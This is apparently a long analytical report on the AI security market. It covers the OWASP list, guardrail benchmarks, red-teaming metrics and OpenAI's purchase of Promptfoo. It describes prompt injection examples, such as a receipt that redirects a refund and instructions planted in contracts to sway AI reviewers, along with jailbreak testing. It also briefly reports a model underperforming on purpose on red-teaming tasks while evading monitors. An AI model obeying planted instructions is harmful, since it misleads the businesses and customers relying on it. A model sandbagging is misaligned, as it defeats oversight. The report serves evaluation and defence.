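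- Guardian agents are AI systems that supervise other agents. In June 2025 Gartner predicted that they would take 10 to 15% of the market for agentic AI by 2030.

Forecasts like this one, and Gartner's forecast for AI security as a whole, depend heavily on which products its analysts count.

Neil Pollock and Robin Williams argue in *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future* (2016) that analysts help create the markets they describe. Once a category has a name, vendors change or relabel products to fit it, and buyers start comparing products they might otherwise have thought unrelated. Pollock and Williams also take analysts' expertise seriously and don't treat rankings as simply for sale. Analysts hear from many customers, who may stop paying if the advice keeps turning out badly. This check is probably weaker for security than for accounting software, because customers can rarely tell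 Gartner how many attacks a guardrail missed.

Analysts' coverage can also affect which products get tested. SecureIQLab considered 18 products for its guardrail test, and one of its grounds for inviting a vendor is coverage in analysts' research or buyer guides. It excluded standalone firewalls for agents, so a start-up that sells only those will have no score from the test.

### What buyers gain and what drops out

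The kettle shop would almost certainly be better off for reading the OWASP list. Before spending anything, it would learn that a receipt can carry hidden instructions. The list also gives risks common names, which help people learn from one another's accidents, and OWASP publishes a regular round-up of AI security incidents sorted by list entry. The 2026 edition matches each risk to nine other frameworks, which saves compliance staff a lot of tedious work. Jason Rebholz, who runs the start-up Evoke Security, recalled that OWASP's research was one of the few resources available when he began working on agents. His company is a sponsor, but his recollection is plausible.

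Much of OWASP's advice concerns design. For prompt injection, OWASP tells developers to assume that an attack will eventually succeed and to limit what the model can then do. For example, a developer could let an agent refund only the card used for the purchase, or not let it issue refunds at all. Neither limit requires a new product. Vendors' feature tables are unlikely to list such limits, so a buyer who knows OWASP's list only through these tables may never consider them.

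Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software firm Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he expected most security professionals to misread the advice to "contain the damage" and add another gate or approval step in front of the agent. Vendors seem to be adapting to the new emphasis. In September 2026 the project took over the Agent Control Standard, which concerns enforcing limits on agents as they run, and WitnessAI, a new Gold Sponsor, welcomed the move. Enforced limits are closer to what OWASP recommends than text filters are, though vendors still have the same reasons to offer the limits that come as a product. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) discussed Akamai's Firewall for AI alongside the new edition within two weeks of that edition's release.

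### Whether developers build differently

There is good evidence that people read the lists. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the latest edition in its first 48 hours. There is much less evidence that developers then write safer applications. Sotiropoulos and his co-authors reported that Microsoft and NVIDIA cite the agentic project's guidance in their own documents, and that GoDaddy runs a naming service for agents based on one of the project's proposals. GoDaddy's service is a real engineering change, but the proposal behind it is separate from the Top 10.

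OWASP's much older list for web applications ranked injection attacks, including SQL injection, first in 2017, third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. Developers may have become better at preventing these attacks, and many programming tools now do so by default, but a rank can also fall because other risks have grown. Advait Patel, a security engineer, gave ReversingLabs the same warning about improper output handling, which fell to tenth place on the 2026 list even though OWASP had widened the category.

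A better test would compare how often the same flaw appears in new applications from teams that used the list and from similar teams that did not. No such comparison seems to exist for the language-model list. The clearest change is in what the list's writers recommend. Wilson said that in 2023 prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, a flaw developers could largely avoid with enough care. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable.

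## Language-model guardrails under independent testing

If some prompt injections will always succeed, a buyer needs to know how many attacks a guardrail stops, how many harmless requests it blocks, and how much delay and cost it adds. Several teams that don't sell guardrails have measured these effects since 2024. Their results differ a lot, largely because they tested different products on different tasks.

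### Three ways to check a request

The simplest guardrails use pattern rules, which look for particular words or sequences of characters. A rule takes almost no time to run, and an engineer can see exactly why it blocked something. But a rule catches only the wordings that somebody thought to include in it.

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. It gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the guardrail blocks anything above a threshold, often 0.5. Small classifiers can answer in a few hundredths of a second and can recognise wordings that were not in their training examples. But a classifier trained on chat messages may learn to associate commands with harm, and then flag any document that is full of them. Many classifiers can process only a few hundred words at a time, so the guardrail has to split a long document and check each piece.

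The third method is to ask a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, whether a request is harmful. This needs no special training and draws on the model's general knowledge, but it is usually slower. The last two methods overlap, because the larger specialised guardrails are language models that developers have retrained solely for moderation.

In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) of Ivo AI, a contract-review company, compared three ways to catch instructions that the other side has slipped into a contract to influence an AI reviewer. They planted nine kinds of instruction in real contracts, then tested five pattern rules, 11 freely available classifiers and two Claude models on the altered contracts.

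The five rules caught two of the nine kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 0.29% of the company's 683 clean contracts. No classifier beat the rules on both detection and false alarms. Two classifiers flagged more than 90% of the clean contracts, and another flagged none but could not distinguish attacked contracts from clean ones. The larger Claude model, Opus 4.8, raised no false alarms and rated every attacked contract as more suspicious than its clean original.

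Heimann and colleagues also tried a cheaper arrangement, in which a smaller Claude model reads every contract and Opus reviews only the ones it flags. This caught 90% of the attacks with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything. The researchers wrote the attacks and designed the arrangement themselves, and there are few documented attacks on real contracts to check it against. Still, the test shows how badly a classifier can do on a kind of text its makers did not have in mind.

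### BELLS: general models against specialised products

BELLS (Benchmark for the Evaluation of LLM Supervision Systems), from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, was the first broad comparison to put general models ahead of specialised ones. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared six general models, simply told to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, with five specialised products: Lakera Guard, Nvidia's NeMo, Meta's Prompt Guard, Protect AI's LLM Guard and WhyLabs' LangKit.

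The test began with 990 plainly worded prompts, split evenly among benign, borderline and harmful. The harmful ones covered 11 categories, from fraud to chemical and biological weapons, with about 30 prompts in each. The researchers then produced more than 5,000 jailbreak versions in three broad styles. Detecting plain harmful prompts and detecting jailbreaks each counted for a quarter of the overall score, and leaving benign prompts alone counted for half.

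| System | Kind | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Jailbreaks flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
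| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The original summary table seems to have its two detection columns the wrong way round, judging by the paper's own results for each category, so they are switched here.)

Each of the six general models scored higher than all five products. The researchers called this a "bitter lesson", after the idea in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat hand-crafted ones. They concluded that none of the five products was good enough for high-stakes use.

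The ranking is less clear-cut than it appears. Mistral Large, the weakest general model, beat NeMo by only 0.005, far less than the margin of error. NeMo was itself built on a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate set of instructions. The formula also gives 0.5 to a filter that never flags anything, which helps explain how LLM Guard scored 0.700 despite missing nearly every plain harmful question.

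LLM Guard and Prompt Guard can reasonably be defended as jailbreak detectors, since a blunt question about making a bomb is not a jailbreak. Mariaccia and colleagues replied, also reasonably, that a real filter has to handle both. A buyer who sees only the word "guardrail" may not know that jailbreak detectors differ from broader filters. GPT-4 may also have had a small advantage because the researchers used it for the first round of labelling, although people then reviewed the borderline and harmful prompts.

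Some models answered prompts that they had separately classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to 30% of cases and Mistral Large in more than half. So an operator could gain some protection by asking the same model twice, once to judge the request and once to answer it.

### BELLS-O: a closer contest

Mariaccia then worked on a larger successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which tested 33 systems from 17 developers and reported each system's detection rate, false-positive rate, delay and cost. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, and Britain's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. The researchers ran the tests of harmful requests and responses five times, and the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests once.

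Such a benchmark can easily give misleading results. In an early test, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful requests, far more than any other system. The researchers were suspicious because they had used another Mistral model to write some of the prompts. When they had an unrelated model paraphrase those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other scores barely changed. The small model had apparently been detecting traces of the other Mistral model's writing style.

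The table shows some of the final results.

| Task | Tool | Kind | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Seconds per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Harmful requests | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 |
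| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 |
| Jailbreaks | PIGuard | Specialised | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 |
| Prompt injection | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 |

In content moderation (spotting harmful requests and responses), the best tools of both kinds detected 93–96% of cases, with no significant difference between the kinds. The specialised tools were about five times faster by group median, which is a good reason to prefer them for a chatbot that has to answer quickly.

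General models did better than specialised detectors on jailbreaks. They had higher median detection on three of the four sets and flagged far fewer harmless requests (a median of 14%, against 50%). The false-positive rates depend partly on labelling, because Waibl and colleagues count a request for a cake recipe as harmless even when it is wrapped in a jailbreak. An operator who wants to block anyone using a jailbreak might not mind Lakera Guard's false-positive rate of 81.9%. But with its default settings, Lakera Guard also flagged about 61 of 300 ordinary harmless requests with no jailbreak, which few businesses could accept.

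Dedicated detectors came first and second on prompt injection, well ahead of every general model. The general models were at a disadvantage because the researchers asked them whether a text was harmful, not whether it contained an injection. An instruction to pay a refund into a different account, for example, doesn't sound harmful on its own. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that a better question might narrow the gap. The detectors may also have had an advantage, because one of the two collections of injections has been public since 2023. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, which lists scores for many guardrails, marks one detector as having trained on that collection.

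Qwen3Guard's 0.0% in the table means that it flagged none of 300 harmless requests, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, the kettle shop would get about 13,000 false alarms from its million requests. A buyer with a lot of traffic needs a much larger harmless sample, which is easy to collect because most of the buyer's own traffic is harmless.

BELLS-O did not cover long conversations, agents or real traffic. Like any fixed set of attacks, it probably also overstates protection against attackers who adapt to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that fixed attacks overstated this protection for several leading defences, including PIGuard.

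### Why the verdict changed

The two studies used different prompts, so comparing them doesn't give a clean measure of whether specialised guardrails improved. Both studies tested two specialised products on plain harmful prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged about 63% in the first study and 70% in the second. Lakera Guard went from 66.5% to 89.6%, but its false-positive rate also doubled, from 10.1% to 20.3%, so part of its rise may come from flagging more prompts of every kind.

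The choice of products probably explains more of the change. The five main products in the first study included at least two jailbreak detectors that were tested on questions outside their specialty. In the second, Waibl and colleagues tested each specialised tool only on the job it was made for, and added several newer moderation models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. These are language models with billions of parameters, so they can probably interpret text much better than a small classifier can. In that sense the bitter lesson still partly holds, because the specialised tools that caught up did so by becoming more like general models.

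The first study also combined all its results into one score and ignored cost and delay, so GPT-4's win would have meant less to a company that needs an answer in a fifth of a second. In the second study, general models still had the better balance of detection and false alarms on jailbreaks, where the tasks were most alike.

Neither kind of tool is uniformly good. In BELLS-O, Google's small ShieldGemma model caught only 18% of harmful requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 65%. Results also depend on settings. Qwen3Guard can label a request "controversial", and its detection rate rises from 82% to 95% if the operator counts that label as harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 10 percentage points more accurate with longer instructions, but the researchers used the same short question for every general model to keep the comparison even.

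Cost was the least stable finding. In an earlier conference abstract, Waibl and colleagues reported that specialised tools were about ten times cheaper for content moderation. In the current version, which covers more systems, they say cost depends more on how the buyer runs the tool. Qwen3Guard costs about 13 cents per 1,000 requests if it handles them one at a time, but less than half a cent if it handles many together.

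### Comparisons by companies with something to sell

Buyers often learn the results of independent benchmarks from the winner's marketing. In 2024, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets in five languages. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced that versions of Granite Guardian took six of the top ten places, with the best scoring 86%. Nvidia and Meta were the only other companies in the top ten. The result was real, but Mariaccia and colleagues complained that GuardBench covered only a narrow set of products, mainly variants of Granite and Llama Guard, and it did not report cost or delay.

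In February 2025 the start-up Guardrails AI published its own comparison of 24 systems in six categories, including jailbreaks and leaks of personal data. *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) describes the comparison as a guide to choosing a product and calls the company "a top performer across multiple benchmarks". Waibl and colleagues point out that the company's own products came first in most categories.

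Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks tools by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks a tool catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. In the jailbreak category, the company's own detector scored 0.8118 and Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.8101, which is effectively a tie on a test with about 3,000 examples. Guardrails AI still called its detector the top performer. The detector was also much faster than Claude, which is a better reason to buy it than the difference in F1.

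A seller can also publish a useful test without entering its own product. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, finished a test of the filters built into three large cloud platforms in March 2025. It switched on every safety filter at the strictest setting, then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked before. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* gives these results for the filters on incoming requests:

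| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| Platform 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| Platform 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

Platform 2 blocked almost as many attacks as Platform 3 with about a twentieth of the false alarms, which made it the best choice for most buyers. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were maths questions. Output filters stopped at most two harmful responses on any platform, partly because the model had often already refused.

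Unit 42 did not name the platforms, saying it wanted to avoid bias, so readers learn that built-in filters vary enormously but not which one to use. That conclusion suits Palo Alto Networks, whose AI security products Unit 42 mentions near the top of the report. I see no sign that Unit 42 distorted the figures, but a public-interest tester would have had more reason to name the platforms.

Commercial laboratories are now entering the field alongside SecureIQLab. NSS Labs, which has the same name and home city as the tester that closed in 2020, announced a method for testing AI guardrails in April 2026. According to CIO Influence, vendors do not see all the test cases in advance. This should make it harder for them to tailor their products to the test, as some antivirus companies did. F5, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails, supported the company's earlier white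 paper on the subject, as Knowles (2026) reported in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*.

### Why a buyer's own data matters

Most public tests are in English, and most use short chatbot messages. To better reflect its own customers' needs, the AI engineering company ML6 tested four products on about 80,000 Dutch prompts modelled on business uses such as an insurance assistant (Sendín, 2026, *Inside AI Guardrails*). The products ran at or near their default settings.

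| Product | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% |
| Azure Content Safety and Prompt Shield | 63.8% | 10.9% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% |

Some of the difficulty is specific to the language. The Dutch word "hoe" means "how", but an English filter may flag it as an insult. Other problems are specific to the business. A customer who has just crashed a car may swear while making a claim, and an insurer does not want to block him. "My dog broke his leg" might be a question about pet insurance, or a request for veterinary advice that the assistant should not give.

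According to his biography on the same page, Sendín has worked with Cisco, whose product had the best overall score. ML6 did not run the prompts in English, so the test can't show how much of the weakness was due to Dutch. Because 37% of the prompts were harmful, about 85% of the product's alerts were correct. In a kettle shop where one request in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% of Cisco's alerts would be correct.

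Detection rates for the same product can differ widely between tests. GuardionAI, which sells a guardrail that competes with Google's Model Armor, publishes a leaderboard called *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* and ranks its own product first. The leaderboard reports that Model Armor caught 10.7% of attacks, compared with 84.6% in ML6's test. The two tests used different prompts and perhaps different settings, so both figures could be accurate. A Portuguese bank could not tell from either figure how well Model Armor would work for it.

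A document's length can affect a guardrail's error rate as much as its language. PIGuard had a false-positive rate of 0.3% on the prompt injections in BELLS-O, but it wrongly flagged 8.6% of Ivo AI's contracts. The higher rate may be due to length alone, because PIGuard checks a contract in pieces and flags the whole document if it flags any piece. If each piece has a 0.3% chance of a false alarm and a contract has 30 pieces, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.997³⁰, or about 8.6%. The close match is partly luck, since the real contracts vary in length and the pieces aren't independent, but a low error rate on short messages clearly doesn't carry over to long documents.

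Detection was also worse on contracts. PIGuard flagged all four planted instructions that read like chatbot commands when tested on them alone, but only 54% of the otherwise clean contracts that contained them. It flagged one of the five instructions written in legal language. A law firm that chose PIGuard for its 92% detection rate in BELLS-O would overestimate how well it detects instructions planted in contracts.

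Results also vary by subject. *GuardSet-X* (2025) compared 19 guardrail models in eight fields, including finance and law, and found that many did much better on some kinds of risk than on others. In BELLS-O, OpenAI's free moderation filter caught 95% of requests about physical harm but only 46% of those about invading someone's privacy. A company that mostly worries about privacy would not see this gap in an average over all categories.

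Buyers can fairly easily test this kind of product privately on their own traffic. Mozilla.ai's catalogue, *Guardrails*, gives developers access to many guardrails through one software library, so they can try several without rewriting their application each time. Getting realistic attacks for the test is hard, because a company that has never noticed an attack has no examples to use.

### Free and built-in guardrails

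Many of the best tools in these tests are free to obtain. Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-120b and PIGuard are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run the trained model. IBM gives away Granite Guardian under a licence that allows commercial use. Based on the costs in BELLS-O, the kettle shop could check a million requests with Qwen3Guard for about $129 in computing, or $4 if it could process them in large batches.

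A start-up that sells plain content moderation has to compete with free tools. It can't easily claim better detection, because the best free tools already match the best general models. It can charge for saving the customer work, since somebody has to run a free model, adjust its thresholds and deal with the alerts. Staff were also a large part of the cost of web application firewalls. None of these tests included the prices guardrail start-ups charge, so the pressure on prices is an inference from the cost of the alternatives.

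Cloud companies also compete with the specialist vendors. A team that builds an agent on Amazon's or Google's service can switch on a filter there without finding a new supplier or sending its customers' messages to another company. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026) lists 17 products, including offerings from Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare as well as the specialists. Five of the 17 are open source or have an open-source edition. Cloudflare finds a customer's language-model services for free on every plan, but charges its large customers extra to detect attacks on those services.

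That leaves start-ups with jobs that free tools do poorly or that differ for each customer. Judging by the contract test, one such job is detecting prompt injection in long documents. Another is writing and maintaining rules for a particular business, such as when an insurance assistant may talk about dogs. Start-ups can also sell dashboards, audit reports and a support line, which are useful and much easier to demonstrate than detection.

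Free guardrails could still give customers who know little about security a decent minimum, as Microsoft Defender did for home computers, but they haven't yet. ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard are both free, but ShieldGemma catches about a fifth as many harmful requests. Amazon's filter missed two-thirds of the harmful prompts in ML6's test. Defender also spent years near the bottom of public rankings that named it. Cloud filters have faced much less of this public scrutiny, and Unit 42's test identifies the platform that missed nearly half of the jailbreaks only as Platform 1.

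## Automated red teaming and OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Automated red-teaming products can supply the attacks a company needs to try out guardrails on its own traffic. Promptfoo, one of the most widely used, began as a free tool that could test models from any developer. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying the company that develops it.

### From a description to a list of failures

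The kettle shop's engineers would start by describing their agent's purpose to the tool. They might write that customers may ask about their own orders and that the agent may refund only the card used for the purchase. Promptfoo's *Getting started* calls this description optional but says that it greatly improves both the tests and the grading. Without it, the tool could not identify a refund to a new account as a failure, since the agent's reply would look polite and helpful.

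The engineers then choose what to test for from more than 50 kinds of failure, including prompt injection, leaks of personal data and hate speech. A language model writes requests designed to cause each kind. The tool can also disguise the requests, for instance by encoding the text or spreading an attack over several messages. A model scores the answers, and NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) calls this model the grader.

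A typical run contains several hundred tests. When an attack fails, the tool can use the agent's answer to write a better attack. According to Promptfoo's *Architecture*, the tool continues until an attack works or it reaches a limit on the number of tries. The report sorts the failures by category and severity, shows the text of each exchange and suggests fixes. The engineers change the agent and run the tests again, and they can set the tests to run automatically with every new version.

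The tool can only attack the parts of the agent that the engineers connect to it. If they connect the chat window but not the attachments, the agent could pass every test without reading a poisoned receipt. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) advises buyers to check that a tool covers instructions hidden in documents and web pages.

### Four scores for the same agent

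People often summarize a run by its attack success rate. Suppose the shop's agent has a 2% chance of complying each time it receives a forbidden request, and a tester has 100 requests to try. The tester could truthfully report any of these results.

| How the tester ran it | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| One try per request, with a perfect grader | 2% |
| 25 tries per request, counting it as a success if any try works | 40% |
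| One try, but half of the requests are harmless questions and any answer counts as a success | 51% |
| One try, but the grader wrongly marks 10% of safe answers as successes | 12% |

The second figure comes from 1 − 0.98²⁵, which assumes that every request is equally likely to work and that the tries are independent. If two of the requests always worked and the other 98 never did, the rate would be 2% no matter how many times the tester tried each one. So two agents with the same score on a single try can differ greatly in how well they withstand a persistent attacker.

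All three distortions occur in published research. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that compared two ways of jailbreaking a Llama 2 model. The study's new method had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an older one. But the new method generated 392 answers to each request and kept the one most likely to be harmful, while the older method had to succeed with a single answer. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

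The same researchers also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without using a jailbreak. They asked for 50 answers to each, using a setting that makes answers more random, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but much of the apparent success of jailbreak methods may come from repeated attempts.

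Some of those 160 requests were not really harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of ten requests in the "political activities" category, one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were fine. The earlier study had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models.

Graders can also be more accurate for one model than for another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team whose graders often misclassified one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models. In their hypothetical example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rate is still 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

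Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* makes these points to the company's customers. It recommends first running the requests with no attack method to see how many "succeed" anyway. It also defends counting the best of many tries, since real attackers often get more than one, as the merchant with the poisoned receipt would by sending another tomorrow. The number of tries should therefore depend on which attacker the shop is worried about, and any published rate should state that number.

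*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reproduced 30 published attacks and ran them all in the same way. Even with this fixed procedure, a single model's attack success rate could range from 0% to 94% depending on the attack, so no one number describes a model. An average over those attacks would be a poor guide to the one that a particular merchant is likely to use.

The rates are more useful to a team that compares its agent with last month's version using the same tests, number of tries and grader. The team should still keep some attacks hidden from its engineers, who may otherwise fix only the ones they have seen.

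### Why a list of failures sells

Red-teaming tools are easier to demonstrate than most security products. In a single meeting, a salesperson can run the tool on the customer's own agent and show, for example, the message that made the agent give away a refund. The customer can then see from the exchange that the problem is real.

Customers can't see which failures a red-teaming tool missed, so they may compare tools by how many failures they find. That favours a tool that tries more often, grades more harshly or counts ten wordings of the same poisoned receipt as ten failures. Companies that sell red-teaming tools want a high attack success rate, while those that sell guardrails want a low one. Some companies sell both. Gray Swan, for example, offers one product that attacks agents and another that protects them, so a long list of failures from the first also helps to sell the second.

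Fixing the failures is a separate task, and the test scores can favor the weaker fix. The shop's engineers could add a filter that blocks receipts containing "pay the refund to". All ten tests would then pass, but the merchant could get past the filter by rewording the sentence. The engineers could instead change the refund system so that it pays only the original card. The agent might still be misled by the receipt and tell the customer that the money is on its way to the new account. A grader that reads only the agent's replies would count this as a failure, even though no money could reach that account.

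Promptfoo lets customers do much of their searching for failures for free, and charges for more testing and for help managing the results. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* describes a free version with up to 10,000 "probes" a month, where a probe is one request to the customer's system. A run of 400 tests with 25 tries each could use up the whole allowance. Paying customers can buy more probes, and they get a shared dashboard, continuous monitoring, tracking of which failures their staff have fixed, and reports on compliance with industry standards. Tracking fixes is useful if somebody checks that they work, but customers will buy compliance reports whether or not anyone does.

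### Is it security theatre?

Governments and AI companies were already presenting red teaming as a main safeguard in 2023, when an American presidential order on AI mentioned it eight times. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined whether it deserved that role by reviewing six public exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises included Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and a large public event at the hacker conference DEF CON.

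All six exercises found harmful behaviour, and none led the developer to hold back the model. Developers often gave few details of what they had fixed, so outsiders could rarely tell whether the fixes were sufficient. Examples of the testers' findings were published for only three of the six. Crowdworkers and conference visitors typically had less than an hour. They tended to return to subjects where the model was easy to break and might leave harder ones untested. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every safety worry "verges on security theater".

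The criticism applies to the claims people make for red teaming, and is weaker evidence that the testing itself was useless. Releasing a model after fixing its problems can be sensible. Feffer and colleagues knew only what the companies had disclosed. They also found that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that other methods seemed to have missed.

Automated products have solved part of the problem since then. A tool doesn't get bored or run out of time, so it will test every category on its menu, including the difficult ones, but it is still limited to that menu. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field concentrates too narrowly on technical flaws in models and that red teaming is a small part of the tools a company needs. The most important question for the shop may be whether an agent should issue refunds at all, and the shop won't find that question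 in a list of failed prompts. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's testers, accepts that there is "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work, and says that red teaming should imitate real attacks on whole systems.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between using red teaming to find examples and using it to measure. One poisoned receipt that works proves that the shop has a weakness, and the engineers can act on it without knowing how often such attacks succeed. A run in which nothing works proves much less, because a better attacker might have succeeded or the attacking model may not have done its best. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this kind of holding back.

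### Promptfoo before the sale

Ian Webster led the team that built language-model products at Discord, a chat service, and found that existing security scanners couldn't test them. He wrote his own tool on nights and weekends and published the code. In 2024 he and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it, with $5 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that the company raised another $18.4 million in July 2025. It had 23 staff by the time of the sale.

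OpenAI did not disclose what it paid. Two news reports instead gave Promptfoo's value after its 2025 investment. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* put it at $86 million, and CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* put it at about $119 million. Both cited the data company PitchBook. The gap is too large to be explained by one figure leaving out the new investment and the other including it, because adding the $18.4 million invested to $86 million gives only about $104 million.

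Reports of how many large companies used Promptfoo differ even more. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that "over 25 percent of Fortune 500 companies" trusted the tools, or more than 125 of the 500 largest US companies by revenue. The Next Web reported "30-plus", or about 6%. The lower number dates from July 2025 and counts companies that were running the paid platform on live products. For the higher one, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that "teams" at those companies rely on Promptfoo, which could include a few engineers using the free version. Both figures may therefore be right, but a buyer reassured by the number of large companies using Promptfoo would want to know which kind of use it counts.

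### What has happened since

OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project and to add Promptfoo's technology to Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run agents. Webster and D'Angelo said the free tool would continue to support models from many developers, and D'Angelo wrote on LinkedIn that it would still accept outside contributions.

OpenAI seems to have kept these promises so far. In an April 2026 copy of the repository, Promptfoo still had the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code, and still invited users to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's and others. It described itself as "Used by OpenAI and Anthropic". Agent Security Index recorded a new release on 25 October and further code changes on 9 November. The free allowance was still 10,000 probes a month.

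On 3 June OpenAI (2026) also announced that it was winding down its own Evals service and recommended Promptfoo, which customers can run on their own computers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set the shutdown for 30 November. Evals let customers test how well their applications worked, and OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* shows that it could test other companies' models too.

Moving tests to Promptfoo was not always easy. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user cboisen looked for a button to export a test in a form Promptfoo could run, but found one that seemed to export only results. OpenAI's guide explains how to rebuild the tests by hand and warns customers to check any rebuilt grader before relying on it. Without this check, a company could mistake a change in the grader for a change in its agent.

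OpenAI's *Red teaming* now directs developers to the free Promptfoo tool and enterprise customers to a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming.

### A tester with a parent company

The best argument for the purchase is that most companies will never look for a red-teaming tool. If Frontier tests an agent while the customer is building it, the customer will learn about the poisoned receipt before launch, when it is easiest to fix. Microsoft Defender reached home users in much the same way. Webster and D'Angelo also expected OpenAI's researchers and access to its models' inner layers to improve the product.

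Customers will get only some of that expertise. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses an automated attacker to strengthen its own models against prompt injection, and considers it too effective to release. Withholding it is a reasonable precaution, since criminals could use it too, but it means customers have to test their agents with weaker attacks than OpenAI uses on its models.

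The objection is that OpenAI now owns a tool that people use to choose between OpenAI and its competitors. A newsletter from TinyFish, a technology vendor, argued that Promptfoo had been valuable because it was neutral, and noted that OpenAI had announced no barrier between the open-source project and its commercial platform. OpenAI could gain an advantage without falsifying anything. Its staff could add attacks that work on Claude sooner than attacks that work on GPT, or take longer to correct a grader that is too lenient with OpenAI's models.

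Such leniency is plausible. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research showing that models used as graders tend to favour their own output, and TinyFish reported that Promptfoo's default red-team grader already ran on GPT-5. The model that writes the attacks also comes from OpenAI unless the user chooses another. Promptfoo seems to have made these choices while it was independent, so the sale probably didn't create the problem, but OpenAI has less reason than an independent owner to look for it.

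Nobody seems to have published evidence that either effect has happened. OpenAI has not reported how many Frontier customers run the tests or how many failures they fix. The end of Evals should bring Promptfoo more users, though some customers may have stopped testing instead. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* suggests that companies using models from several developers now have a reason to prefer a neutral tester, but it gives no figures for customers who have left. In November, Agent Security Index still recommended Promptfoo to readers who wanted one free tool for both ordinary tests and red teaming.

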